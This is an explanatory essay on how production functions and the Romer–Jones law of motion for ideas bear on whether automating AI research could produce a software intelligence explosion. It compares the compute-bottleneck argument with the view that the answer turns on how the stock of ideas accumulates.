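# The limits of static production functions for modelling how accumulated ideas raise future productivity

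## Production functions, stocks of ideas and growth rates

A production function gives the output obtainable from a set of inputs. Economists have used such functions for about a century to study factories, industries and whole economies. More recently, AI forecasters have applied them to AI research, where the output is discoveries and the two main inputs are researchers' thinking and the computing power used to run experiments. They want to know whether research would speed up if AI systems took over the thinking, and whether that acceleration would sustain itself.

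A static production function relates the inputs of one period to the output of the same period, so it can't represent how a discovery made this year can make next year's research more productive. To represent that, a model needs a second equation for how the stock of discoveries grows. Much of the disagreement about runaway AI research is about the relative importance of these two equations.

### Inputs and output

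Miller (2008), in *An Assessment of CES and Cobb-Douglas Production Functions*, a working paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, defines a production function as the maximum output that different combinations of inputs can yield "using a given technology". In a bakery, the inputs are ovens and bakers, the output is loaves, and the technology is the recipes and know-how. The function can be written as Y = A·F(K, L), where Y is loaves per day, K is ovens, L is bakers and A is the level of technology.

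How much a second baker adds to a bakery with one oven depends on how readily bakers can replace ovens, which the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures. The rate at which the bakery can trade bakers for ovens while keeping output fixed changes with its ratio of ovens to bakers, K/L. The elasticity σ is the percentage change in K/L that goes with a one percent change in that rate. In a competitive market, the rate equals the wage divided by the rent of an oven. So if σ is 0.5 and wages rise 10% relative to oven rents, the bakery will raise K/L by about 5%.

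In general σ could differ from one mix of inputs to another. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function has the same σ everywhere:

F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on K. To see what σ does, set γ to one half, hold K at 1 and let L grow:

| σ | Output at L = 1 | Output at L = 10 | Output at L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
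| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 |
| infinite | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 |

With σ near 0, output nearly equals the smaller of K and L, and ninety-nine of the hundred bakers stand idle. At σ = 0.5, the extra bakers raise output somewhat, but adding more of them can never raise it above 2. This limit will be important when K represents computing power.

At σ = 1 the exponent ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but its limit is K^γ·L^(1 − γ). This is the Cobb–Douglas function, which the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas fitted to US manufacturing in 1928. With this function, a tenfold increase in L multiplies output by the same factor (about 3.2 in the example) however large L already is. When σ is above 1, extra labor raises output by more, and some output is possible with no K at all. A bakery with no oven produces no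 bread, so σ above 1 describes baking poorly. Economists call the inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1, and Growiec and Muck describe the difference as crucial for long-run growth.

Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the CES function to economics in a 1961 paper. Biddle (2020) reconstructs from archives how that paper came about in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*. Solow had already used a formula of the same type as a worked example in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), though only for the range in which the inputs are substitutes.

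The function is still only a modelling assumption. Miller found that economy-wide estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, were inconsistent. The conditions under which many firms' production functions add up to a single one are so strict that real economies do not meet them, so a good statistical fit may be an artifact. The same doubt applies to a single function for all of AI research, which lumps together very different kinds of experiments and thinking.

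### How Solow's model adds time

A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment, such as the number of ovens in the bakery this morning. A flow is a quantity per unit of time, such as loaves baked per day or ovens bought per year. A stock changes when a flow adds to it or drains it, and accumulation is the running total of these changes. The technology term A is also a stock. On any one day it is a fixed number, because the bakers work with the recipes they have. It may be higher next year, but Y = A·F(K, L) does not determine by how much.

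Solow supplied the missing rule for one stock, physical capital. In his model K stands for machines and buildings, and people save a constant fraction s of output and turn it into new capital:

dK/dt = s·F(K, L).

In any period, the capital stock and the labor supply are given, and the production function determines how much output they produce. Saving turns part of that output into capital, so the next period begins with a larger capital stock.

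A small example shows the loop. Let output be √(K·L), with 100 machines (K), 100 workers (L) and a saving rate of 20%. In the first year output is 100, of which 20 becomes new machines. In the second year 120 machines yield an output of 109.5, and in the third 141.9 machines yield 119.1. The production function stays the same, but output follows a path through time because part of each year's output becomes an input the next year. The growth rate falls from 9.5% to 8.7% and then to 8.1%, because more machines share the same 100 workers and each new machine adds less than the one before.

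Solow let the labor force grow too, at a constant rate n. Writing r for capital per worker, he reduced the model to one equation:

dr/dt = s·F(r, 1) − n·r.

The first term is new capital per worker, and the second is the capital needed to equip new workers at the existing level. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the two terms become equal from any starting point. Capital and output then both grow at rate n, and output per worker stays constant. A country that doubles its saving rate grows faster until it reaches a higher level of output per worker, but its growth rate then returns to n. This difference between raising a level and raising a growth rate comes up often in the debate about AI.

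The shape of F still matters. In Solow's CES-type example, Y = (a√K + √L)², which has σ = 2, capital per worker may never reach a steady level. Capital substitutes for labour easily enough that output per unit of capital never falls below a². If s·a² exceeds n, capital and output per worker rise without limit, even with no technical progress. The elasticity of substitution can therefore determine whether growth lasts, but it does so through the accumulation rule. With the same F and no saving, capital would never grow.

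Solow had no such rule for technology. He let A rise at a steady rate g, independently of everything else in the model. In the Cobb–Douglas case with weight γ on capital, output per worker then grows at g/(1 − γ) in the long run, regardless of the saving rate. When he applied the framework to US data, the result surprised him. Solow (1987) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, that output per hour of work doubled between 1909 and 1949, with about seven-eighths of the increase coming from technical change "in the broadest sense" and the rest from more capital per worker. This breakdown depends on market prices reflecting fairly well what each input contributes, and the seven-eighths is a residual, so it includes the effect of better-educated workers as well as better techniques. Even so, most of the growth came from A, which the model left unexplained.

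### Why ideas are different from machines

The rule for capital cannot be applied directly to technology by replacing machines with ideas, because ideas do not behave like machines. The growth economist Jones distinguishes between objects and ideas. Objects include land, oil and computers. Ideas are instructions or recipes, such as those for turning sand into computer chips.

Every bakery in the country can use the same recipe at once, whereas an oven that is baking one batch cannot bake another. Economists call goods like the recipe nonrival. Romer gives two ways to think about them. If we treat a design as separate from the medium that stores it, any number of firms and people can use it simultaneously. Or we can treat the medium as the good, in which case the first unit is expensive and every later one costs nothing.

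A bakery chain can double its output by opening a second set of bakeries with as many ovens and bakers as the first, because both sets can use the same know-how. Doubling capital (K) and labour (L) while holding the stock of ideas (A) fixed is therefore enough to double output, and doubling A as well quadruples it. Ideas also last. A recipe works as well after a thousand loaves as after one, at least until a better recipe replaces it, whereas an hour of oven time can be used only once.

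Owners can keep others from using an idea through secrecy or patents, but seldom completely. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, therefore called technology "partially excludable". Some ideas are also useless without new equipment. Solow built a model around that possibility in the late 1950s and was puzzled when it fitted the data no better than the simpler model.

Romer's larger step was to make technology a product of the economy. In his model, new ideas come from deliberate investment by people who expect to profit from them, so A needs its own equation, with research effort on the right-hand side. This equation cannot copy dK/dt = s·F(K, L), in which a unit of saved output always becomes a unit of capital. Research effort does not produce ideas at a fixed rate, because earlier discoveries may make the next one easier or may have used up the easy ones. Economists disagree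 about how to write this relationship, and the choice affects a model's results. In a 2001 addendum to his lecture, Solow complained that the models of endogenous growth he had seen all rested at some point on "an essentially arbitrary linearity assumption", and that their striking results depended on it.

### AI research as a production process

AI research fits the scheme fairly naturally. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, models software progress as the product of two inputs, cognitive labor for designing better algorithms and compute for testing them. Software here means every source of progress except additional compute, including training algorithms, data and fine-tuning. To find out whether a new training method works, a researcher has to train some models with it and some without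 it. Devising the method is cognitive labor, L, whether a person or an AI system does it. The chips that run the trial are research compute, K, which excludes the chips that run AI systems working as researchers and those that train the final product.

How far more thought can make up for fewer experiments is an open question. Researchers might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from each one, but some ideas may only show their worth in a large trial. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other, and Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats it as central to the debate over an intelligence explosion.

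Research produces a flow of discoveries that add to a stock, A, usually measured as algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a given result takes half the compute. Once AI systems do the research, this stock feeds back into the inputs, because with a better algorithm the same chips can run more or abler AI researchers, and the compute for experiments may also go further. Few other fields have such feedback; a better drug, for example, does not increase the number of chemists. The post *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that a CES function of K and L does not include this feedback.

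### Good's argument, and three things it might mean

The idea that such a loop could run away predates the economic work on it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

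Good also answered an economic objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought it fairly probable that, if such a machine were possible, one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent.

If one accepts the premises of Good's argument, each machine can design a better one, but the argument doesn't establish how fast the machines improve. Each might take longer than its predecessor to design the next, or make a smaller improvement. Good also imagined the machine acquiring new equipment along the way. The present debate is often about a narrower case, the software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating while the stock of chips and the amount of human labor stay fixed.

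"Explosion" can cover several outcomes, the weakest of which is a one-time increase in the rate of progress. If AI systems took over research and software then improved steadily at three times the old rate, the world would change a great deal, but progress would not keep accelerating. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates this sort of speed-up for the case in which no software intelligence explosion occurs, assuming that compute for training and running AI continues to grow at a constant exponential rate.

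Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the feedback loop keeps raising the growth rate, rather than ever larger supplies of chips or people from outside. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a test for acceleration, which is that each doubling must take less time than the last. A feedback loop alone does not guarantee this. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output becomes new input. Inputs then grow by 2 units, or 1%. If 400 units of input produce 40, growth is still 1%, which is ordinary exponential growth. If 400 instead produce 80, growth is 2%, and if 800 then produce 320, it is 4%. Acceleration requires output to more than double when accumulated input doubles.

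Each doubling of the human population once took less time than the one before. According to Forethought's figures, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

A singularity is a stronger condition than accelerating growth, because it requires some quantity in the model to reach infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty-four months. But growth can also accelerate forever without a singularity. If the nth doubling takes 12/n months, so that doublings take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, the first hundred take a little over five years, but the total time has no upper limit and the quantity is finite on every date. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a singularity is a sign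 that the model leaves out whatever would eventually stop the growth. Forethought expects any real acceleration to be one stretch of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as the system nears physical limits.

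## The view that scarce compute puts a ceiling on research

One of the main objections to a software intelligence explosion is that research would run short of compute for experiments. If AI systems took over the thinking while the stock of chips stayed the same, there would be far more ideas to test but no more chips to test them on. On this view, extra thinking would hardly speed up research past some point.

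Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 post from a research institute that studies AI trends, puts this in economic terms. Research progress depends on two inputs, cognitive effort and the data that experiments produce. If the two are complements, software alone can drive an acceleration only until compute runs short, and then more chips are needed. AI could speed up chipmaking too, but only after firms used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that support that chain.

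### Why research needs compute

AI developers spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, account for only 9.6% of spending on R&D compute at OpenAI, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The pattern holds at very different scales, with OpenAI spending $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and MiniMax spending $141 million. These budgets suggest that experiments are worth a lot to a company with its present researchers. But the ceiling depends on how much progress a company with a million AI researchers could make with the same experiments, which can't be inferred from these budgets.

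Some experiments may also have to be large. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) examined whether rapid algorithmic advances could produce runaway progress, and reported that the improvements that help most at large scale are the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. If that holds generally, researchers who thought hard about small trials would still tend to miss the most valuable discoveries.

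Epoch AI also observed that, among software fields, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This match suggests that experiments matter, though Epoch AI acknowledged that it does not establish how far experiments complement researchers' effort. Epoch AI further noted that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically accelerating science.

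That second point is now somewhat dated. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But coding is only one task within research, so discoveries need not have risen as much.

Cunningham and colleagues count compute bottlenecks among the best evidence against acceleration. One bottleneck they describe arises in training rather than in experiments, because some algorithms may help only in large training runs. In their extreme case, capability is C = min(A, T)·T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability while A is below T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until the developer gets more training compute.

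They consider it established that algorithmic progress so far has favored large scales. But developers may have found algorithms that favor large scales because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for any other kind. In any case, a bottleneck in training limits how much a discovery is worth. The rest of the argument concerns bottlenecks in experiments, which limit how fast researchers make discoveries.

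### Deriving the ceiling

Scarce compute puts a ceiling on research output only when σ is below 1, as in the bakery example. In the Cobb–Douglas case, research still needs some compute for experiments, but extra labor can raise output without limit.

To find it, set research compute K to 1, meaning today's level, and measure cognitive labor L in multiples of today's labor. The CES function becomes

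F(1, L) = [γ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks as L grows. At ρ = −1, for example, L^ρ is 1/L, and a hundredfold increase in labor cuts it to 0.01. As L grows without limit, the second term in the bracket vanishes and F approaches

γ^(1/ρ).

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson interprets F as the pace of software progress relative to today's. The ceiling is then the fastest pace that unlimited AI labor could reach on today's chips. Davidson sets γ to one half, which simplifies the formula to 2^(−1/ρ) and puts the ceiling at twice today's pace when ρ = −1 and 32 times today's pace when ρ = −0.2.

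| σ | ρ | Pace with 100 times today's labor | Pace with a million times today's labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 6.8 | 46 | 102 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ when σ is close to 1. Raising σ from 0.83 to 0.87 triples the ceiling, and at σ = 0.91 (ρ = −0.1) it is 1,024. Few economic estimates are precise enough to distinguish between these values of σ.

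A ceiling may also be too far off to matter for some time. At ρ = −0.2, even a million times today's labor raises the pace only to 24, still short of the ceiling of 32. Forethought therefore concludes that a bottleneck of this strength would make little difference in the early stages of an explosion, when labor has grown between tenfold and a thousandfold. That is fair for a tenfold increase, which gives a pace of 2.8, compared with 3.2 if there were no ceiling. But a thousandfold increase gives a pace of 10, compared with 32 if there were no ceiling, a substantial gap.

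The ceiling also depends on the weight γ. With the inputs at today's levels, γ is the percentage by which the pace rises when compute rises by 1%, so a value of one half assumes that equal percentage increases in compute and labor are now equally useful. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that compute makes up 59% to 75% of what AI companies spend on research. They take two-thirds as their central value for γ, assuming that competitive companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. Raising γ from one half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

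### The comparison with manufacturing

Calculating a result from the formula requires a value for σ in AI research, but Epoch AI knew of no good estimate. It looked instead at other parts of the economy, where inputs often complement each other significantly, as in US manufacturing.

*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) estimated how easily capital replaces labor in US manufacturing by building up from data on individual plants. When wages rise, a plant can use more machines and fewer workers. Production can also move from plants that rely on labor to plants that rely on machines, even if no plant changes its methods. Combining the two effects gave an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, stable since 1970. The version published in *Econometrica* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) gave a range of 0.5 to 0.7, with a slight decline over time.

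In the analogy, chips take the place of machines and AI researchers that of factory workers. An elasticity of 0.7 means ρ is about −0.43, which gives a ceiling of 5.0 when γ is one half. Forethought rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets a ceiling of about 6. An elasticity of 0.5, the bottom of the published range, gives a ceiling of only 2. The later version of the paper therefore strengthens the sceptics' case, if manufacturing is a good guide to AI research at all.

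Epoch AI did not rely heavily on the analogy. It called the quality of its evidence low and accepted that σ in AI research might be 1 or more, but it thought the comparison should make a software-only singularity unlikely by default. Forethought reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. It doubts that these estimates apply to AI research, partly because it finds a ceiling below 10 implausible. Borrowed values of σ can serve as a first guess, but direct evidence about AI research should quickly override them.

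### From a maximum pace to a slowdown

Epoch AI used the 0.7 elasticity to argue for a limit on the total gain in efficiency, not just on its pace. It wrote that, at that value, any software-only singularity would fizzle out after "less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency". Its post does not show how it reached this figure, and Forethought, trying to reconstruct the argument, was unsure where it came from.

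The ceiling alone cannot make progress peter out. Suppose that software efficiency now doubles every year, that ρ is −0.4, and that unlimited AI labor arrives overnight. The pace jumps to 5.7 times today's, so a doubling takes about nine weeks. If the CES function is the whole model, every later doubling also takes about nine weeks. Efficiency rises about 50-fold in the first year and about 2,500-fold in two years. Progress stops accelerating after the jump, so this isn't a software intelligence explosion, but it doesn't slow down either.

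Progress slows down only if ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of efficiency halves the pace that a given research effort can sustain, the pace still starts at 5.7 times today's, but it falls to 2.8 times when efficiency has doubled and 1.4 times when efficiency has quadrupled. After about fourteen months, efficiency is 5.7 times its starting level and research is back to today's pace. From then on, it is slower than today. The speed-up therefore ends within an order of magnitude of efficiency gains, as Epoch AI said.

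The general calculation uses the two parameters of the law of motion that describe returns to effort and the difficulty of finding ideas, λ and β. Let A start at 1 and let M be the ceiling on effort. The pace relative to today's is then M^λ·A^(−β), which falls back to 1 when

A = M^(λ/β).

In the example, λ and β both equal 1. With M at 5.7, the gain up to that point stays below tenfold as long as the returns to research, λ/β, are below about 1.3. With returns of 2, the gain would be 32-fold. The size of the fizzle thus depends on both the elasticity of substitution and the returns to research.

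The compute bottleneck argument therefore has two premises. The first is that, with compute fixed, extra labor can raise the pace of research only so far. This concerns how inputs combine at a given moment, which a CES function can express. The second premise, that the same inputs produce slower research as discoveries accumulate, concerns change over time, and no value of σ implies it.

Careful sceptics consider both the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the need for inputs other than researchers' effort. Before comparing AI research with manufacturing in its post, Epoch AI wrote that the plausibility of the feedback loop depends crucially on how fast ideas get harder to find. It put the chance of a software-only singularity at about even if researchers' effort were the only input, then argued that this assumption was probably wrong.

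Epoch AI's earlier work also started with a dynamic model and added the compute bottleneck as a correction. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* models software progress with an equation whose only input is cognitive labor and in which β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Epoch AI warned that this equation would overstate the case for a singularity if progress also needed experiments and better software did little to reduce the compute those experiments use.

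An imagined exchange in Forethought's note also shows that the premises support different conclusions. An advocate of the explosion grants that progress will stop accelerating once researchers make the best possible use of their experiments, but argues that it can stay very fast. The sceptic answers that once researchers have found the easy ideas, each new one takes more experiments, so with a fixed supply of compute progress must slow down. Without this answer, the advocate could still claim that progress will stay very fast, which is most of what makes an explosion alarming.

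Ho and Whitfill state the combined argument mathematically. If sustained growth in research effort requires both inputs, and compute does not grow, effort ends up proportional to compute, however many AI researchers there are. A larger λ/β cannot restore the explosion, because adding AI researchers no longer increases effort.

In Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, research effort has an upper limit whenever σ is below 1, and growth can still explode only if φ is above 1. In that case β is negative, and each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier, so even constant effort brings ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

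A CES function is therefore static, but this does not refute the sceptics just described. The objection would succeed against someone who inferred a fizzle directly from an elasticity of 0.7, without any claim about ideas. These sceptics do make such a claim, as their second premise, and the objection only identifies where it enters their argument. The premise has a good deal of support outside AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. An opponent may do better to attack the first premise, by arguing that σ is not below 1 or that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that researchers can run more experiments on the same chips.

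### What the ceiling does limit

The ceiling limits the first jump in the pace of research, regardless of how ideas accumulate. On the day that AI systems take over research, the stock of ideas is the same as on the day before, so nothing has yet become easier or harder to discover, and any change in pace must come from the change in current inputs. If σ is below 1, the pace cannot at first rise by more than a factor of γ^(1/ρ), whatever the value of φ. The limit is lower if parallel researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so that λ is below 1. With λ at one half, a ceiling of 32 on effort becomes a ceiling of 5.7 on pace.

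The actual jump depends on how much labor automation adds. If automation multiplies effective labor by 100, with γ at one half and λ at 1, the pace of research rises 3.9-fold at ρ = −0.4, sixfold at −0.2 and tenfold at 0. People who expect ideas to become easier to find disagree with the sceptics about what happens in the following months, but they have no reason to expect a larger jump on the first day.

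Complementarity also weakens the feedback loop long before research reaches the ceiling. At ρ = −0.4, with γ at one half, 1% more labor raises research effort by 0.5% at today's mix of inputs. After a tenfold increase in labor, another 1% raises effort by only 0.28%, and after a hundredfold increase by 0.14%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude more generally that a loop strong enough to accelerate progress at one time may later become too weak to do so, in which case the spurt of growth would be temporary.

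All of this holds for a fixed stock of chips. The ceiling on research effort is γ^(1/ρ)·K, so it rises in proportion to research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research kept its share of that capacity, the ceiling would rise just as fast, so someone could doubt a software-only explosion and still consistently expect rapid progress. Epoch AI expects AI to keep advancing and eventually speed up economic growth greatly, mainly through more computing infrastructure and broad automation of work.

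## The view that the answer depends on the stock of ideas

The ceiling on the pace of research applies to a given stock of ideas, and some modellers think the debate should start from how that stock grows. According to the LessWrong post on automated research with constant compute, an explosion would come from a feedback loop over many periods. Even if extra AI researchers could hardly speed up research on today's chips with today's algorithms, the algorithms they did find might make the same chips more productive next year, and a CES function has no term for this later gain.

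On this view, forecasters need an equation for how the stock of ideas changes over time. They usually take one from the growth theory that economists developed in the 1990s to explain why countries keep getting richer.

### How Romer and Jones modelled discovery

Romer used a simple law of motion. The stock A counts designs for new goods, and each researcher produces designs at a rate proportional to the researcher's own education and to the number of designs that already exist. Adding up all the researchers gives

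dA/dt = δ·H·A,

where H is the total education and experience of the people in research and δ is a constant. Romer compared a college-educated engineer working today with one working a century ago. Both have the same schooling, but today's engineer gets more done because other engineers solved so many design problems in between. Patents do not block this effect. The inventor of a widget can stop others from making widgets, but can't stop them from reading the patent application and learning something that helps them design another product.

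Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ·H, so a research staff of constant size keeps the stock of ideas growing exponentially forever. Romer acknowledged that this followed from making research productivity rise in exact proportion to A. He wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If research productivity rose less than proportionally, growth would slow. He thought theory could not settle whether research opportunities were running out, and he saw no evidence in recent history that they were.

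The equation also implies that twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate, permanently. With a growing population, economic growth would therefore keep getting faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialized countries contradict this prediction, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model that fits them. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gives the law of motion in the form that AI forecasters now use:

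dA/dt = θ·A^φ·L^λ,

where L is research labor, θ is a constant and φ is below 1. Romer's equation is the special case in which φ and λ both equal 1.

If φ is below 1, the stock of ideas grows in the long run at λ·n/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of research labor. If λ is 1, φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, ideas grow by 4% a year. Moving more people into research raises the level of A and speeds up growth for a while, but it leaves the long-run rate unchanged, just as a higher saving rate does in Solow's model. Exponential growth ends once the number of researchers stops growing.

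Older historical evidence fits both equations. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, noted that the economist Michael Kremer had found evidence of accelerating growth going back to one million BC, as Romer's equation predicts, but that this evidence also fits the version with φ below 1. Population growth sped up over most of that time, which would make ideas grow faster in either model.

Other economists kept φ at 1 and avoided the unwanted prediction by assuming that a larger population works on proportionally more kinds of product. Each product line then has no more researchers than before and improves no faster. Jones pointed out that this works only if the number of product lines grows in exact proportion to population. If the same assumption held for AI, a growing workforce of AI researchers would spread itself over ever more projects without speeding up any of them. That is possible, but nobody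 has a strong reason to expect the proportion to be exact.

### What the exponents measure

The exponent φ reflects the net result of two opposing effects. Earlier discoveries can help researchers make new ones, which Jones calls "standing on shoulders". They can also leave fewer easy discoveries to make, which Jones compares to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each fish may be harder to catch than the last.

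To see what different values mean, suppose the stock of ideas quadruples while research effort stays the same:

| φ | New ideas per year | Growth rate of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as many | unchanged |
| 0.5 | twice as many | half |
| 0 | unchanged | a quarter |
| −0.5 | half as many | an eighth |

At φ = 0.5, past discoveries make researchers more productive. When the stock of ideas quadruples, the same number of researchers find twice as many new ideas each year, but the stock's growth rate halves because it is now four times as large. People who say that ideas build on each other and those who say that ideas are getting harder to find may therefore be describing the same field. For AI, the growth rate matters more, because forecasters usually measure software progress in doublings of efficiency.

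With constant effort, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, where β = 1 − φ.

The exponent λ describes how the flow of discoveries changes with the number of researchers when the stock of ideas is held fixed. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow. Jones expects λ to be lower, because researchers working in parallel will sometimes duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 41% more discoveries, and it takes four times as many to double the flow. Although λ appears in the law of motion, it describes the flow at a single moment, so in principle one could measure it without waiting for the stock of ideas to change.

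For the stock of ideas, A, to grow at a constant rate, effort must grow just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ones, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of A. Each doubling of effort then doubles the stock λ/β times. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a nearly identical measure, the number of times software doubles when the cumulative work on it doubles. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative work soon grows at the same rate, so the two measures agree.

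### When AI systems do the research

In Jones's economy, the number of researchers depends on population, whose growth the model takes as given. Once AI systems do the research on a fixed number of chips, labor instead grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, or L = c·A. Putting this into the law of motion gives

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·(c·A)^λ = C·A^(φ + λ),

where C = θ·c^λ is a constant. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of C·A^(φ + λ − 1).

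If φ + λ exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as ideas accumulate. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth slows. Because β = 1 − φ, the condition for a rising growth rate is the same as λ > β, or λ/β > 1 when β is positive.

Following a single discovery around the loop leads to the same condition. Suppose the discovery raises efficiency by 1%, so that the chips can run 1% more AI researchers. With returns to research of 0.5, these researchers eventually raise efficiency by another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. With returns of 2, the successive gains are 1%, 2%, 4% and so on, and their total grows without limit.

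A field can therefore slow down under human researchers and speed up under AI ones. If φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, each doubling of A reduces the growth rate by about 19% with a human staff of constant size. If AI systems replace the staff and their number grows in proportion to A, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15%, even though the difficulty of finding ideas hasn't changed. A long history of diminishing returns in other fields is thus weaker evidence against an explosion than it first appears.

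The derivation rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that research is fully automated. If people still did an essential part of the work, doubling efficiency would not double the labor. The second is that compute for experiments never holds research back, so effort consists of labor alone. The growth theorists made a similar simplification. Romer let only human capital and existing knowledge produce new designs, which he called an extreme specification, and Jones left physical capital out of research to keep the model simple. This may do little harm in a theory of the whole economy, but in AI research it leaves out compute, the input that the sceptics think will run short.

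The equation L = c·A is also narrow, because it refers only to the efficiency of running AI systems, whereas much of the data on software progress concerns the efficiency of training them. Some advances make AI researchers better rather than more efficient to run. Forethought counts such an advance as a doubling of software if it raises AI systems' total cognitive output as much as doubling their efficiency would. This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody knows how many ordinary AI researchers equal one with better ideas.

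Romer assumed that all researchers could use the entire stock of knowledge, but AI companies keep many of their discoveries secret, so a company's AI researchers may build on a smaller stock than the field as a whole has. The stock of knowledge (A) and the research labour (L) have to refer to the same group, and returns to research could differ between one company and the whole industry.

### Two futures with the same present

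Write m for the total exponent, φ + λ. Integrating the law of motion shows that each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − m) times as long as the one before. At m = 0.8 this factor is 1.15, and at m = 1.2 it is 0.87. If the first doubling takes a year, the times in years are:

| | m = 0.8 | m = 1 | m = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd doubling | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 6th doubling | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
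| 11th doubling | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Total for 11 doublings | 24.2 | 11.0 | 6.0 |

At m = 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into 1/(1 − 0.87) years, or about 7.7 years, so the equation has a singularity at that date. At m = 0.8, the stock of ideas also grows without limit, but it remains finite at every date.

These cases can have the same production function and the same output today. Suppose two companies have the same numbers of chips and AI researchers and the same flow of discoveries. λ is 0.5 for both, but φ is 0.3 for one and 0.7 for the other. If each company doubled its AI labor for a day, the flow would rise by 41% in both. An economist who tried every combination of labor and compute that day would estimate the same λ and the same elasticity of substitution for both companies, but could not tell which was heading for a singularity, because φ can be estimated only when A changes.

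Even then, the difference takes time to see. If both companies start at the same pace and the first doubling takes twelve months at m = 0.8, it takes about ten and a half months at m = 1.2. Errors in measuring algorithmic efficiency could easily hide a gap of that size. Forecasters who want to know φ in advance have to infer it from the historical record of research effort and progress, which is difficult.

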